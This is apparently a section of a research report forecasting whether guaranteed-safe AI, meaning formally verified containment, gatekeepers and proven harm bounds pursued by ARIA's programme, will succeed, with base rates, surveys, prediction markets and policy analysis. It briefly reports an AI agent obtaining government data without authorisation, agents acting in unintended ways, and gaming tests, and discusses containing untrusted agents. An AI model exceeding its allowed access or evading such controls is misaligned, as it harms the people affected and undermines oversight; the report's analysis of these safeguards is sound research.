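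### Whether AI-written proofs break the trend

People wrote the proofs for all the software in the first class. If AI now writes them, the effort those projects took may no longer be a guide. Ammann concedes that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size" and bets that AI will change this.

Results in mathematics support her. Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The system proposes proof steps in Lean, a checker accepts or rejects them, and the system trains further on the successful proofs. It proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Some of these proofs took it days, far longer than the students had.

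Progress on harder collections was very fast during 2025. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 (about 7%) of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set taken from an undergraduate competition. In December, ByteDance reported 88% for its system Seed-Prover 1.5. Both figures come from the developers, but Lean checks each proof, so a system can't score with an argument that only sounds right.

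Software has moved in the same direction. The clearest sign is the 82% that Tegmark's team reported for code and proofs in Dafny. Most tasks in such tests are far smaller than a kernel, but AI can already write programs as large as one. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, which would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. A proof for a program of that size is a reasonable next target. The eight ARIA projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, should show whether today's systems can reach it.

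For the mathematics problems, as for Tegmark's test problems, someone had already stated what the system should prove. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started, and PutnamBench came with formal statements. The results therefore don't measure how much work it takes to write a specification or the risk of getting it wrong.

How much effort AI could save by writing proofs depends on how much of a project's work is proof. The seL4 kernel took 13.7 person-years, of which 2.2 went into writing the kernel, about 0.5 into its two formal specifications, and 11 into the proofs specific to seL4. If AI cut the proof work a hundredfold, the total would fall to about 2.8 person-years, a fifth of the original, making verified software much cheaper to produce. But in a hypothetical project of the same size, where the proof took one person-year and the rest went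 into modelling a hospital and deciding what counts as harm, the same hundredfold saving would cut the total by just 7%.

Making proofs easier to produce does improve specifications indirectly. When the seL4 team tried to prove that the kernel's design matched its abstract specification, they had to make about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these fixed mistakes, and the others made the proof easier. Attempting a proof exposes mistakes where two descriptions of a system disagree, but not mistakes that both share. The people who wrote the specification for the HACMS geofence had no second description of what they wanted.

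AI might also help people write specifications and world models. ARIA is funding tools that would flag hidden assumptions and unexpected cases for the experts who audit those specifications and models. But these tools have no equivalent of the Lean checker, which can reject a bad proof in seconds, so progress on proofs is weak evidence about how fast the tools will improve. Because of the 2025 results, a forecaster should raise the estimate for level 1 a great deal, for level 2 somewhat, and for level 3 only a little.

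### When the class is empty

At level 3, nobody has proved, or tried to prove, a useful bound on the harm from an AI system that does open-ended work among people. With no successes and no attempts, Laplace's rule returns its starting assumption, (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. It also gives 50% for level 4, which nobody has tried to reach either. Since level 4 includes level 3, both figures can be right only if success at level 3 makes success at level 4 certain, and no one believes that.

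Counting years instead of projects fills the class but creates a different problem. If an event has not happened in n years, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens at least once in the next k years at

k / (n + k + 1).

The modern theory of program proofs goes back at least to a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. If the count starts then, 57 years have passed without a guaranteed open-ended system, and the chance of one in the next ten years is 10/68, or 15%. If it starts in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues named the field, only two years have passed, and the chance is 10/13, or 77%. Both estimates use the same evidence and differ only in the starting date.

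Neither date is clearly wrong, but the rule doesn't suit either because it gives every year the same chance of success. Hardly anyone was working on the problem in 1975, and AI could not write proofs in 2015. Counting from the earlier date is therefore too pessimistic about years in which people are really trying, while counting from the later date is too optimistic because it ignores decades in which researchers learned how hard it is to specify the behaviour of much simpler systems.

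With so few cases, the estimate depends more on the initial assumption than on the data. A common alternative to Laplace's assumption adds half a success and half a failure to the record instead of one of each. After ten failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8.3%, and the alternative gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, the two rules give nearly the same estimate, 79.4% and 79.7%.

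### One container with two base rates

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI agent to schedule appointments but doesn't trust it. An engineering team proposes to run the agent inside a verified container, where it can read the appointment book and suggest changes to a clerk. The team will prove that the agent can't alter any file or open any other connection, whatever it tries.

As software, the container resembles RockSalt and the partition that held the HACMS red team. Eight successes in eight attempts give it a 90% chance. But the hospital's managers describe the project as a guarantee that the agent will do no harm, which puts it in the class of guarantees for open-ended AI. A forecaster might count 50 general-purpose models that companies have released, find that none came with such a guarantee, and estimate the chance at 1/52, or about 2%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 47,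 even though the team, the code and the proof are the same.

Both figures are also poor estimates for their own classes. The 90% comes from a list of finished systems, which leaves out projects that were never finished. The 2% comes from counting 50 products as failed attempts at a guarantee, though their makers never attempted one. Without those products, the class is empty and the estimate goes back to 50%.

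The forecaster should estimate the chance that the team completes a sound container, and then the chance that such a container keeps patients safe. Averaging the estimates from the two classes to get 46% would be a mistake, because one class concerns whether the agent stays in the container and the other whether patients stay safe. The agent can harm patients without leaving the container, for instance by suggesting a schedule that delays an urgent operation, which a busy clerk then approves.

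Past projects can inform the first of these probabilities. An estimate of 60% might be reasonable after lowering it for abandoned attempts and raising it for proofs becoming easier to produce. There is no reference class for the second, so the forecaster has to return to the inside view and judge how well anyone can specify a harmless schedule. If that judgement is 10%, the chance of a container that really protects patients is 6% (60% × 10%), and nearly all the uncertainty in that figure comes from the 10% estimate.

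## What surveys and forecasting platforms can show

The 10% chance that anyone can specify a harmless hospital schedule was one forecaster's guess. Surveying other people who know the subject could help check it, but no survey appears to have included a question about the probability that guaranteed-safe AI will succeed at any level. The nearest substitutes are a ranking of research areas, a poll on spending priorities and a few very small prediction markets.

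### A ranking of research areas

The ranking comes from *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so, each choosing the categories they knew.

Raters scored their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings, out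 of a maximum of 25.

Guaranteed-safe AI appears by name in the description of the area "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which ranked 45th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. The table compares the top four areas with all six in the theory and provable safety category.

| Area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
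| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures, including guaranteed-safe AI | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
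| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| Embedded agency (agents that reason about themselves as part of their world) | 59 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| Causal analysis of AI systems' incentives | 71 | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) | 8.41 |
| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |

Everyone who chose the theory category saw all six of its areas, so roughly the same dozen people probably rated each one. Comparisons within the category are therefore fairer than comparisons with the areas at the top of the table, which other people rated. Guaranteed-safe AI came first in the category, and control theory, which supplied the Lyapunov functions that Ammann hopes to use for power grids, came last.

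### What twelve answers can support

O'Brien and colleagues found more disagreement about the area that includes guaranteed-safe AI than about any other. The mean and variance they published for its tractability fit only one set of answers. Five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant advances, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. Eight of the twelve therefore held strong views in one direction or the other, although the average of 3.33 was only mildly positive.

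Opinions on importance were also split. Two possible sets of answers fit the published figures. In both, at least seven of the 12 respondents gave the highest rating, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

With so few raters, one person's answer can change an area's rank a lot. If one of the three people who strongly disagreed about tractability had strongly agreed instead, the area would have risen from 45th to 32nd. If one of the five who strongly agreed had strongly disagreed, it would have fallen to 54th. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, it would have ranked sixth.

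A standard 95% confidence interval for the guaranteed-safe area's average tractability rating runs from 2.2 to 4.4, or from just above "disagree" to beyond "agree". Even the comparison with oversight of AI agents, which nine people rated, is inconclusive. Agent oversight scores 0.89 higher on tractability, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.54, so the gap could easily be due to chance in who responded.

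These calculations treat the raters as a random sample, which they weren't. O'Brien and colleagues picked example papers for each area and began by inviting each paper's first author. For guaranteed-safe AI, those papers were the 2024 position paper and a paper by Bengio on bounding harm. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether any of the five enthusiasts were rating their own work.

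The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people disagree sharply about guaranteed-safe AI, but very little can be concluded from its exact rank of 45th. The survey is also fair evidence that respondents in early 2025 preferred practical testing to theory, because that pattern appears across many areas.

### Why a tractability rating is not a probability

The rating of 3.33 out of 5 measures agreement with a statement about progress, not a chance of success of about two in three. Researchers can make steady progress towards a goal they will never reach. The gains in automated verification that Tegmark reported several months after the survey closed are a significant, measurable advance, but they don't show whether anyone can specify what counts as harm in a hospital.

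The statement also concerns an extra $10 million, and people could strongly disagree with it for different reasons. One person might think guaranteed-safe AI is impossible. Another might think it needs far more money, since ARIA alone has committed £59 million. A third might expect ordinary AI companies to build the necessary tools anyway, as Dalrymple expected when ARIA cancelled its plan for a specialised team. All three would rate tractability at 1, even though they might put the chance of reaching success level 2 at 1%, 20% and 80% respectively.

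The importance rating is based on a statement in which the problem is already solved and the solution adopted, so it doesn't provide the missing probability of success. Promise therefore combines the value of success with the effect of a little more money, but leaves out the chance of success. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term and expensive research.

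Ratios between promise scores are also meaningless, because they depend on how the answers are numbered. The top area's score is 1.6 times that of the guaranteed-safe area, but it would be 1.9 times as high if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4.

### Technical research at the 2026 summit

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on risks to humanity's survival, answered a survey about priorities. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. One question asked respondents to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 who answered, 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest.

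Someone who thinks technical research is valuable but already well funded would have left it out, so the low rank doesn't show that respondents expected the research to fail. The survey also treated technical research as a single option, so respondents couldn't indicate that they wanted much more money for guaranteed-safe AI and much less for other technical research.

The results led to an argument about who had been invited. One commenter thought the organisers had selected heavily for people who shared an outlook that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended memos that promoted one of the priorities in the survey. An organiser replied that it was fair to select for concern about existential risk at such an event, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

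Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the usual circle, including academic machine learning and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Nobody in the exchange mentioned people who verify software for a living, though they know best how much work a proof takes.

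Interviews leave a similar gap. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 conversations with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which work would most reduce existential risk, the experts were most enthusiastic about interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), evaluations and governance. Guaranteed-safe AI isn't among the favourites, but the position paper that named it appeared after the last interview. The interviewer also warns that someone who didn't mention a view may still hold it.

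### Markets with six traders

Questions on forecasting platforms are about dated events, so the answers come closer to real probabilities. Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities and build a public record, doesn't appear to have a question on guaranteed-safe AI, ARIA's programme or verified AI systems. Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money on them, has at least four relevant questions.

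The most ambitious question is Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?* ("EoY" means end of year). It would resolve as yes if a company openly used a gatekeeper for quality assurance "in an actual industry with actual customers" and acknowledged the influence of ARIA's programme or similar ideas. In June 2025, the market probability was 66%, with six traders. After the question closed on 1 January 2026, the probability was 15%, with ten traders, and the question was still unresolved in February.

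This event sounds like success level 2 but could be much easier to achieve, because the gatekeeper could guard any AI, however simple. One user objected that even a thermostat would qualify, which would be little evidence that the approach can reduce existential risk. The question's author confirmed that ordinary quality assurance was enough.

Manifold's question *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published* had a mid-2025 deadline and looser criteria. Toy problems counted, and the rules required only that the researchers cite ARIA's programme or similar ideas. In April 2025 the market probability was 88%, with three traders. Just after the question closed in July, it was 1%, with six traders.

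In mid-2025, the price on one market implied that an industry would likely be using a gatekeeper by the end of the year, while the price on the other implied near certainty that nobody had yet published even a toy version. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but hardly any forecaster would have made both.

Prices like these move easily because Manifold sets them by formula. In a simple version of the formula, a pool holds Y shares that pay out on yes and N that pay out on no. The probability of yes is N / (Y + N), and each trade keeps Y × N constant. If the pool started with 100 of each, one person could push the price from 66% to 15% by betting about 166 units of play money, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, but an average over the whole site doesn't show how accurate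 the forecast is on a question with six traders.

Of the other two questions, Manifold's *Will TA2 funding be solicited in 2025?* was only about whether ARIA would invite applications for the second technical area of its programme. One user called the bet "quite orthogonal" to whether the agenda would succeed, because other groups were pursuing the same goal without ARIA's money. Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* assumes success. Its three traders bet on the properties that "provably safe AI" will have once Yudkowsky agrees that it exists, and put the chance that it won't use machine learning at 52%. None of the four prices can be used as an estimate of the agenda's probability of success.

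### When the experts underestimate AI

A larger panel of better-chosen people could still be wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records about the future of AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

When forecasts depend on the same factor, counting the wrong ones can greatly overstate the evidence against the forecaster. Suppose an expert gives each of ten benchmark records a 30% chance of being broken, and AI systems break all ten. If the records were independent, the chance of this was 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and the expert is plainly miscalibrated. But if all ten depended on how fast AI in general improved, the expert may have misjudged only that, and the ten broken records amount to one 30% event.

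Suppose, though, that the error is real, and that events to which experts give a 30% chance happen 60% of the time. The odds are then 3 to 2 rather than 3 to 7, or 3.5 times as high as the experts thought. The same correction would raise a 50% estimate for success level 1 to 78%, which seems reasonable because that level depends heavily on how well AI writes proofs. It would also raise a 5% estimate for level 3 to 16%, which is much harder to defend because level 3 depends more on specifications.

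Faster progress could even lower an estimate for level 4, because dangerous systems would also arrive sooner. The institute's finding is therefore a reason to adjust the estimates for particular steps rather than raise every estimate.

### Questions that events could settle

In the earlier example, the proponent gave a five-step plan a 24% chance of success and the sceptic gave it 0.1%. If a survey asked only about the whole plan, the most likely outcome would reveal little about whose estimate was better, because both expect failure and it is only 1.3 times as probable on the sceptic's figures as on the proponent's. On a single step, which the proponent gives a 75% chance and the sceptic 25%, either outcome is three times as probable on one person's figures as on the other's. A good survey would therefore ask about individual steps as well as the whole plan, and would tie each question to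 an observable event.

These are examples of what it could ask at each level.

| Success level | Possible question |
|---|---|
| 1 | By the end of 2028, will code with a machine-checked proof from one of ARIA's eight projects run on at least a million devices? |
| 2 | By the end of 2030, will a learned controller have run part of a public power grid for a year, with no more failures than its published bound allows? |
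| 3 | By the end of 2035, will AI systems with independently checked safety bounds earn at least a tenth of all revenue from AI? |
| 4 | By the end of 2035, will every country with a leading AI developer require such a bound before release? |

The fourth question is only a proxy, because a law might come too late or require too weak a bound, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Forecasters would need to agree in advance on someone to judge unclear cases, as the two people who bet on the lock did.

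All the questions except the first, which concerns particular projects, describe what a system does without using any programme's name for it, so they still apply if a programme changes its plans. ARIA, for example, moved away from the gatekeeper design in November 2025, while Manifold's question about deploying a gatekeeper was still open.

The most useful conditional question would be about the world model, which seems to be the source of most of the disagreement. Before the start of a year, a team could publish a model of a particular power grid, with a proof that an affordable controller meets the specification. At the end of the year, anyone could check whether the recorded demand and breakdowns had stayed within the model's limits. Forecasters would estimate the chance that a model passes this test by 2028. They would also estimate the chance of reaching level 2 by 2030 if a model passes,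 and the chance if none does.

The answers can be checked against each other straight away. Someone who says 40%, 50% and 5% is committed to a chance of

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%

for level 2. If they said 10% when asked directly, they should reconsider at least one answer. Events can score only one of the two conditional estimates, because either a model passes or none does.

Calibration questions would need to resolve within months, so that funders know which forecasters to trust before the larger questions are settled. At least about twenty questions are needed. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance and the true rate is 50%, about 10 will happen instead of the 14 the forecast implies. Even if 70% were correct, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in twenty. Some of the questions should be about specifications, such as how many serious gaps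 an outside team will find in a published specification within six months, because a forecaster who is good at predicting proof benchmarks may be poor at predicting these gaps.

The choice of raters matters just as much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.57 for people in industry. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would need a briefing, preferably written jointly by a proponent and a sceptic, before they could judge a world model.

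A single average of survey answers would mainly reflect who was invited. If ten proponents put the probability of success at 24% and two sceptics put it at 0.1%, the simple average is 20%. With two proponents and ten sceptics giving the same answers, it is 4%. A survey should therefore publish separate results for proponents, sceptics and people in neither camp, such as grid engineers and forecasters with good records.

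Raters should also explain their answers in writing. O'Brien and colleagues invited comments on every area but reported them in detail for only four, and guaranteed-safe AI wasn't one of the four. A funder therefore can't tell whether the three people who answered "strongly disagree" on its tractability thought the work was hopeless or $10 million was too little.

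## Whether guarantees would arrive in time and be used

Even if every expert in a survey expected guaranteed-safe AI to work, success level 4 would remain in doubt. The method has to be ready before anyone deploys AI systems dangerous enough to need it. The developers of those systems also have to adopt it, although it will make their products less capable or more expensive. Once level 3 is taken for granted,

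P(level 4) = P(ready in time) × P(adopted, if ready in time).

The illustrative table of success levels gave this last step a 20% chance. That figure could come from a 60% chance that the guarantees are ready in time and a 1 in 3 chance that they are then adopted, or from a 20% chance that they are ready in time and certain adoption. Diplomacy would help most in the first case, and faster research would help most in the second.

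### Five years or sixty

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that when he wrote down his plan in 2022, he expected the work to take 5 to 10 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this absurdly short. He remembers Connor Leahy calling the project hopeless and saying it would take 30 to 60 years, which would be 2052 to 2082. Leahy doesn't appear to have published this forecast, so the only source for it is Dalrymple's recollection. One reader of the 2023 post about the plan similarly expected the world model to take closer to 60 years than 6.

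If the method is equally likely to be ready at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032, and the deadline is the start of 2030, the chance of it being ready in time is 60%, because three of the five years come before the deadline. On the longer forecast, the chance is zero. The table repeats the calculation for other deadlines, and its last column gives the two forecasts equal weight.

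| Deadline (start of year) | 5 to 10 years | 30 to 60 years | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2030 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 2032 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 27% | 63% |

The table's 0% and 100% values are too confident because real forecasts don't cut off sharply at particular dates, but the table is still useful for comparing how the two forecasts respond to the deadline. Between 2027 and 2032, each extra year adds 20 percentage points on the shorter forecast and nothing on the longer one.

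The shorter forecast may also start too early. Under ARIA's mid-2025 schedule, programmers would finish the toolkit in August or September 2027, and teams in two to four application areas would deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of that year. If everything had gone to plan, 2027 would have brought success level 2 in a few domains, not a method that every AI developer could use. The 13 years in the simplified game from Dalrymple's original thesis, counted from 2024, end in 2037. He was describing what governments might come to believe, not making a forecast, but treating it as a forecast implies zero probability of meeting a 2030 deadline.

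### A deadline that depends on policy

The deadline is also unknown. In *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That range covers most rows in the table.

Uncertainty about the deadline doesn't necessarily lower the estimate. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2027 to 2033, instead of exactly in 2030, the chance of being in time on the shorter forecast is 58%, almost the same as before. The chance would be much lower if the deadline were probably close.

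Governments could also change when superintelligence arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has since published *AI 2040: Plan A* with his team. In this scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the US and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo gives roughly 25–30% odds to a future with international coordination, hardware that verifies compliance, and democratic decisions about the values of superintelligent systems.

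Suppose there is a 27% chance of a deal that moves the deadline to 2040, and that without a deal the deadline is 2028. On Dalrymple's original forecast, the chance of being in time is then

0.27 × 100% + 0.73 × 20% ≈ 42%,

and the deal contributes nearly two thirds of it. On Leahy's forecast, the deal makes no difference, because even 2040 is too early.

### Faster AI shortens the work and the deadline

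In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson, who wrote the essay, thought that AI good enough to transform the modelling would arrive only when the danger did. Both effects are real, and a small calculation shows when each outweighs the other.

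Suppose the remaining work would take three years of tasks that AI can speed up, such as finding proofs, and one year of tasks that it can't, such as getting scientists and regulators to agree on a specification. Suppose also that dangerous systems are five years away at the present pace. The method would then be ready in four years, with a year to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the first part of the work takes a year and a half, and the method is ready in two and a half years. But dangerous systems would also arrive in two and a half years, so any further acceleration would make the method late.

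In general, let A be the years of work that AI speeds up, H the years that it doesn't, and D the years until the deadline. If AI progress becomes s times as fast, the method is in time only when

A/s + H ≤ D/s, or s ≤ (D − A)/H.

The human part of the work limits how quickly the project can finish. Dalrymple wants thousands of scientists to audit the world model, so H could easily be more than a year. If H were three years, the project in the example would be late even without any acceleration.

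The result assumes that AI speeds up proofs and the development of dangerous abilities by the same factor. If AI made the proofs four times as fast but only halved the time until dangerous systems arrive, the work would take 1.75 years and be finished before the deadline, which would be 2.5 years away. Proponents therefore need evidence that AI is getting better at proofs and at writing specifications faster than it is becoming dangerous.

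### What ARIA cancelled in 2025

ARIA had to act on both effects in the autumn of 2025. On 25 June, it had invited applications for a single £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's £59 million. The winner would develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper design during 2026 and 2027. ARIA had already paid a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

The conditions were unusual for a research grant. The host had to be a UK non-profit with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that its AI served society at large. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, and other funders had to promise at least £3.6 million. Applicants could write up to 10 pages about their technical plans and up to 40 about the organisation. They had to explain how they would work with the leading AI companies and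 with institutes abroad, so that the method could spread worldwide without encouraging a race. The host would also take over maintaining the toolkit's code in 2027. ARIA was therefore trying to create an institution that could get guaranteed-safe AI adopted, as well as a laboratory that could build it.

Applications were due to close on 1 October. In the interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised he could stop the selection so close to the closing date. He agreed quickly, and so did ARIA's chief executive. His account suggests that they decided around the end of September, about two months before the announcement.

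His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations.

The chance that ARIA would select nobody is a poor guide to whether guaranteed-safe AI will work. Dalrymple didn't think the goal was impossible, and he expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway.

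According to the same interview, the closer deadline made Dalrymple want the programme to have an impact sooner. He chose cybersecurity partly because software developers learn quickly whether something works. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

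AI companies may well develop the abilities that the cancelled team would have developed, but they have no obvious reason to create a non-profit with a protected mission and plans for international cooperation. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance among the programme's open questions. Cancelling the team could therefore have made adoption less likely, even if the judgement about readiness was correct.

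### The programme after the change

In her thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million into the toolkit. She judged timely international consensus less likely, so she replaced the plan for a global agreement with work that can be useful to one hospital or power company at a time.

She leaves open whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", which directly affects the deadline. The toolkit doesn't require anyone to trust the AI agents that write the proofs, but how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The programme therefore keeps reviewing whether to assume that the models will stay steerable. If they don't, the tools could lose much of the AI help they rely on just when people need them most.

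Ammann's programme now accepts proposals for security-critical software on a rolling basis. Teams build components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each component. ARIA expects to fund a small number of projects and may make no awards in some rounds. A successful project would reach success level 1, but none of the projects requires an AI developer to accept limits on its own models.

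### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

Dalrymple no longer leads this work. He became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director.

Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. The next best thing, he said, was to control AI systems and limit the damage. He thought machines might do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people within five years, and called the transition "very high risk". By July he had added a judgement about politics to this one about timing, and had come to put the chance of catastrophe below 5%. Quotations from him on the danger of AI should therefore include the month, although he thought in both months that guarantees would come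 too late.

He gave three reasons why developers and governments won't agree to use only guaranteed systems. First, China is trying to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Even if that effort fails, it is credible enough to make Chinese leaders less willing to accept a slowdown. Second, data centres are easy to hide, so neither side could be sure that the other was keeping its promises. Third, most of those involved don't believe that their own AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe. He thinks coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more, but perceived risk has been falling since about 2024.

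A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. A country is deciding whether to join an agreement to use only guaranteed systems. If it stays out, there is a chance r that its own AI causes a catastrophe, with a loss of 100 units. If it joins, it avoids this risk but gives up 10 units of economic value. There is also a chance d that the other side cheats and gains the upper hand, with a loss of 50 units. Joining is the better choice when

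100r > 50d + 10.

With a 10% chance of cheating, the country should join if it estimates its own risk at more than 15%. If China's progress with chips raises the chance of cheating to 30%, the threshold rises to 25%. A government that estimates its risk at 50% would still join, while one that estimates it at 5% would not.

As recently as October 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026), the level at which Dalrymple expects coordination to become easy. But Irving is only one researcher, and Dalrymple's condition is that governments and companies all believe the risk is that high and know that the others do.

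Joining may also mean giving up far more than 10 units. Dalrymple estimates that his strictest method suits tasks worth 5–12% of GDP, and in his original thesis he hoped for 6% of the value of unconstrained AI. Some readers doubted from the start that anyone would accept such a loss without worldwide enforcement. If joining means giving up 40 units, the threshold in the example rises to 55%, so even a government that shared Irving's estimate would stay out. A method that sacrificed less value could therefore help coordination as much as greater fear of AI would.

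Someone who accepts Dalrymple's pessimism might put the deadline at 2028 and the chance of adoption at 5%. The step from level 3 to level 4 then has a 1% chance (20% × 5%) instead of the 20% in the illustrative table. This lowers the overall chance of level 4 from 1% to 0.05%, even though the technical work is unchanged.

### What he still thinks is possible

Dalrymple still considers it feasible for the US and China to agree to keep their most capable models from the general public, or to offer them only behind filters that block dangerous requests. Both sides could continue to compete in military and economic uses, so neither would have to trust the other very much. Such a deal could prevent some disasters, but it would not count as level 4 because it would not require guarantees.

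He also sees a new use for the tools. He expects many AI systems to be trustworthy and some to be rogue, and he thinks the trustworthy ones can cooperate closely enough to contain the rogue ones if they can check proofs about each other's work. This plan doesn't require every developer to adopt the method, but it assumes that most advanced AI is already trustworthy. The original design avoided that assumption by treating the AI as dangerous. His evidence for it is largely his own long conversations with recent models, which he admits he can't transfer to anyone else. A forecaster who doesn't share his confidence in those models has little reason to give the new plan better odds than the old one.

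### Regulation and warning incidents

Universal adoption is unlikely if it is voluntary. If ten developers can build dangerous systems and each independently has a 90% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. A law that binds all ten avoids this problem, at least within one country.

Governments became more willing to intervene in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, somewhat like the approach of the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These results are a good argument for demanding something stronger than tests.

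So far, though, governments have mostly responded with more testing. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He spoke after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had behaved in unintended ways. In one incident in Australia, an OpenAI agent obtained information from a government website without authorisation. Narayan promised procedures to contain such incidents and support the people affected.

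Dalrymple accepts that a major warning incident, clearly different from ordinary misuse, could revive coordination, but he thinks such an incident is unlikely. The incidents of 2026 were smaller, but they show that an incident can change policy without creating demand for proofs. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a major incident before the deadline, a 50% chance that governments respond with binding limits, and a 10% chance that those limits require proven bounds rather than tests, licences or a ban. This route adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of adoption.

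International agreement looks difficult even on testing. The Tribune also cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. If close allies disagree about who may test a model first, a treaty between rivals that requires formal proofs will be much harder to reach.

Regulators also need a prototype they can cite, so adoption depends partly on how early a method is ready. A later commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post gave the complete lack of prototypes after two years as the main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. An early demonstration, even in a toy world, would make a law easier to write, but if a method arrived just before the deadline, legislators would have no time to pass one.

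### Insurance and the demand for secure software

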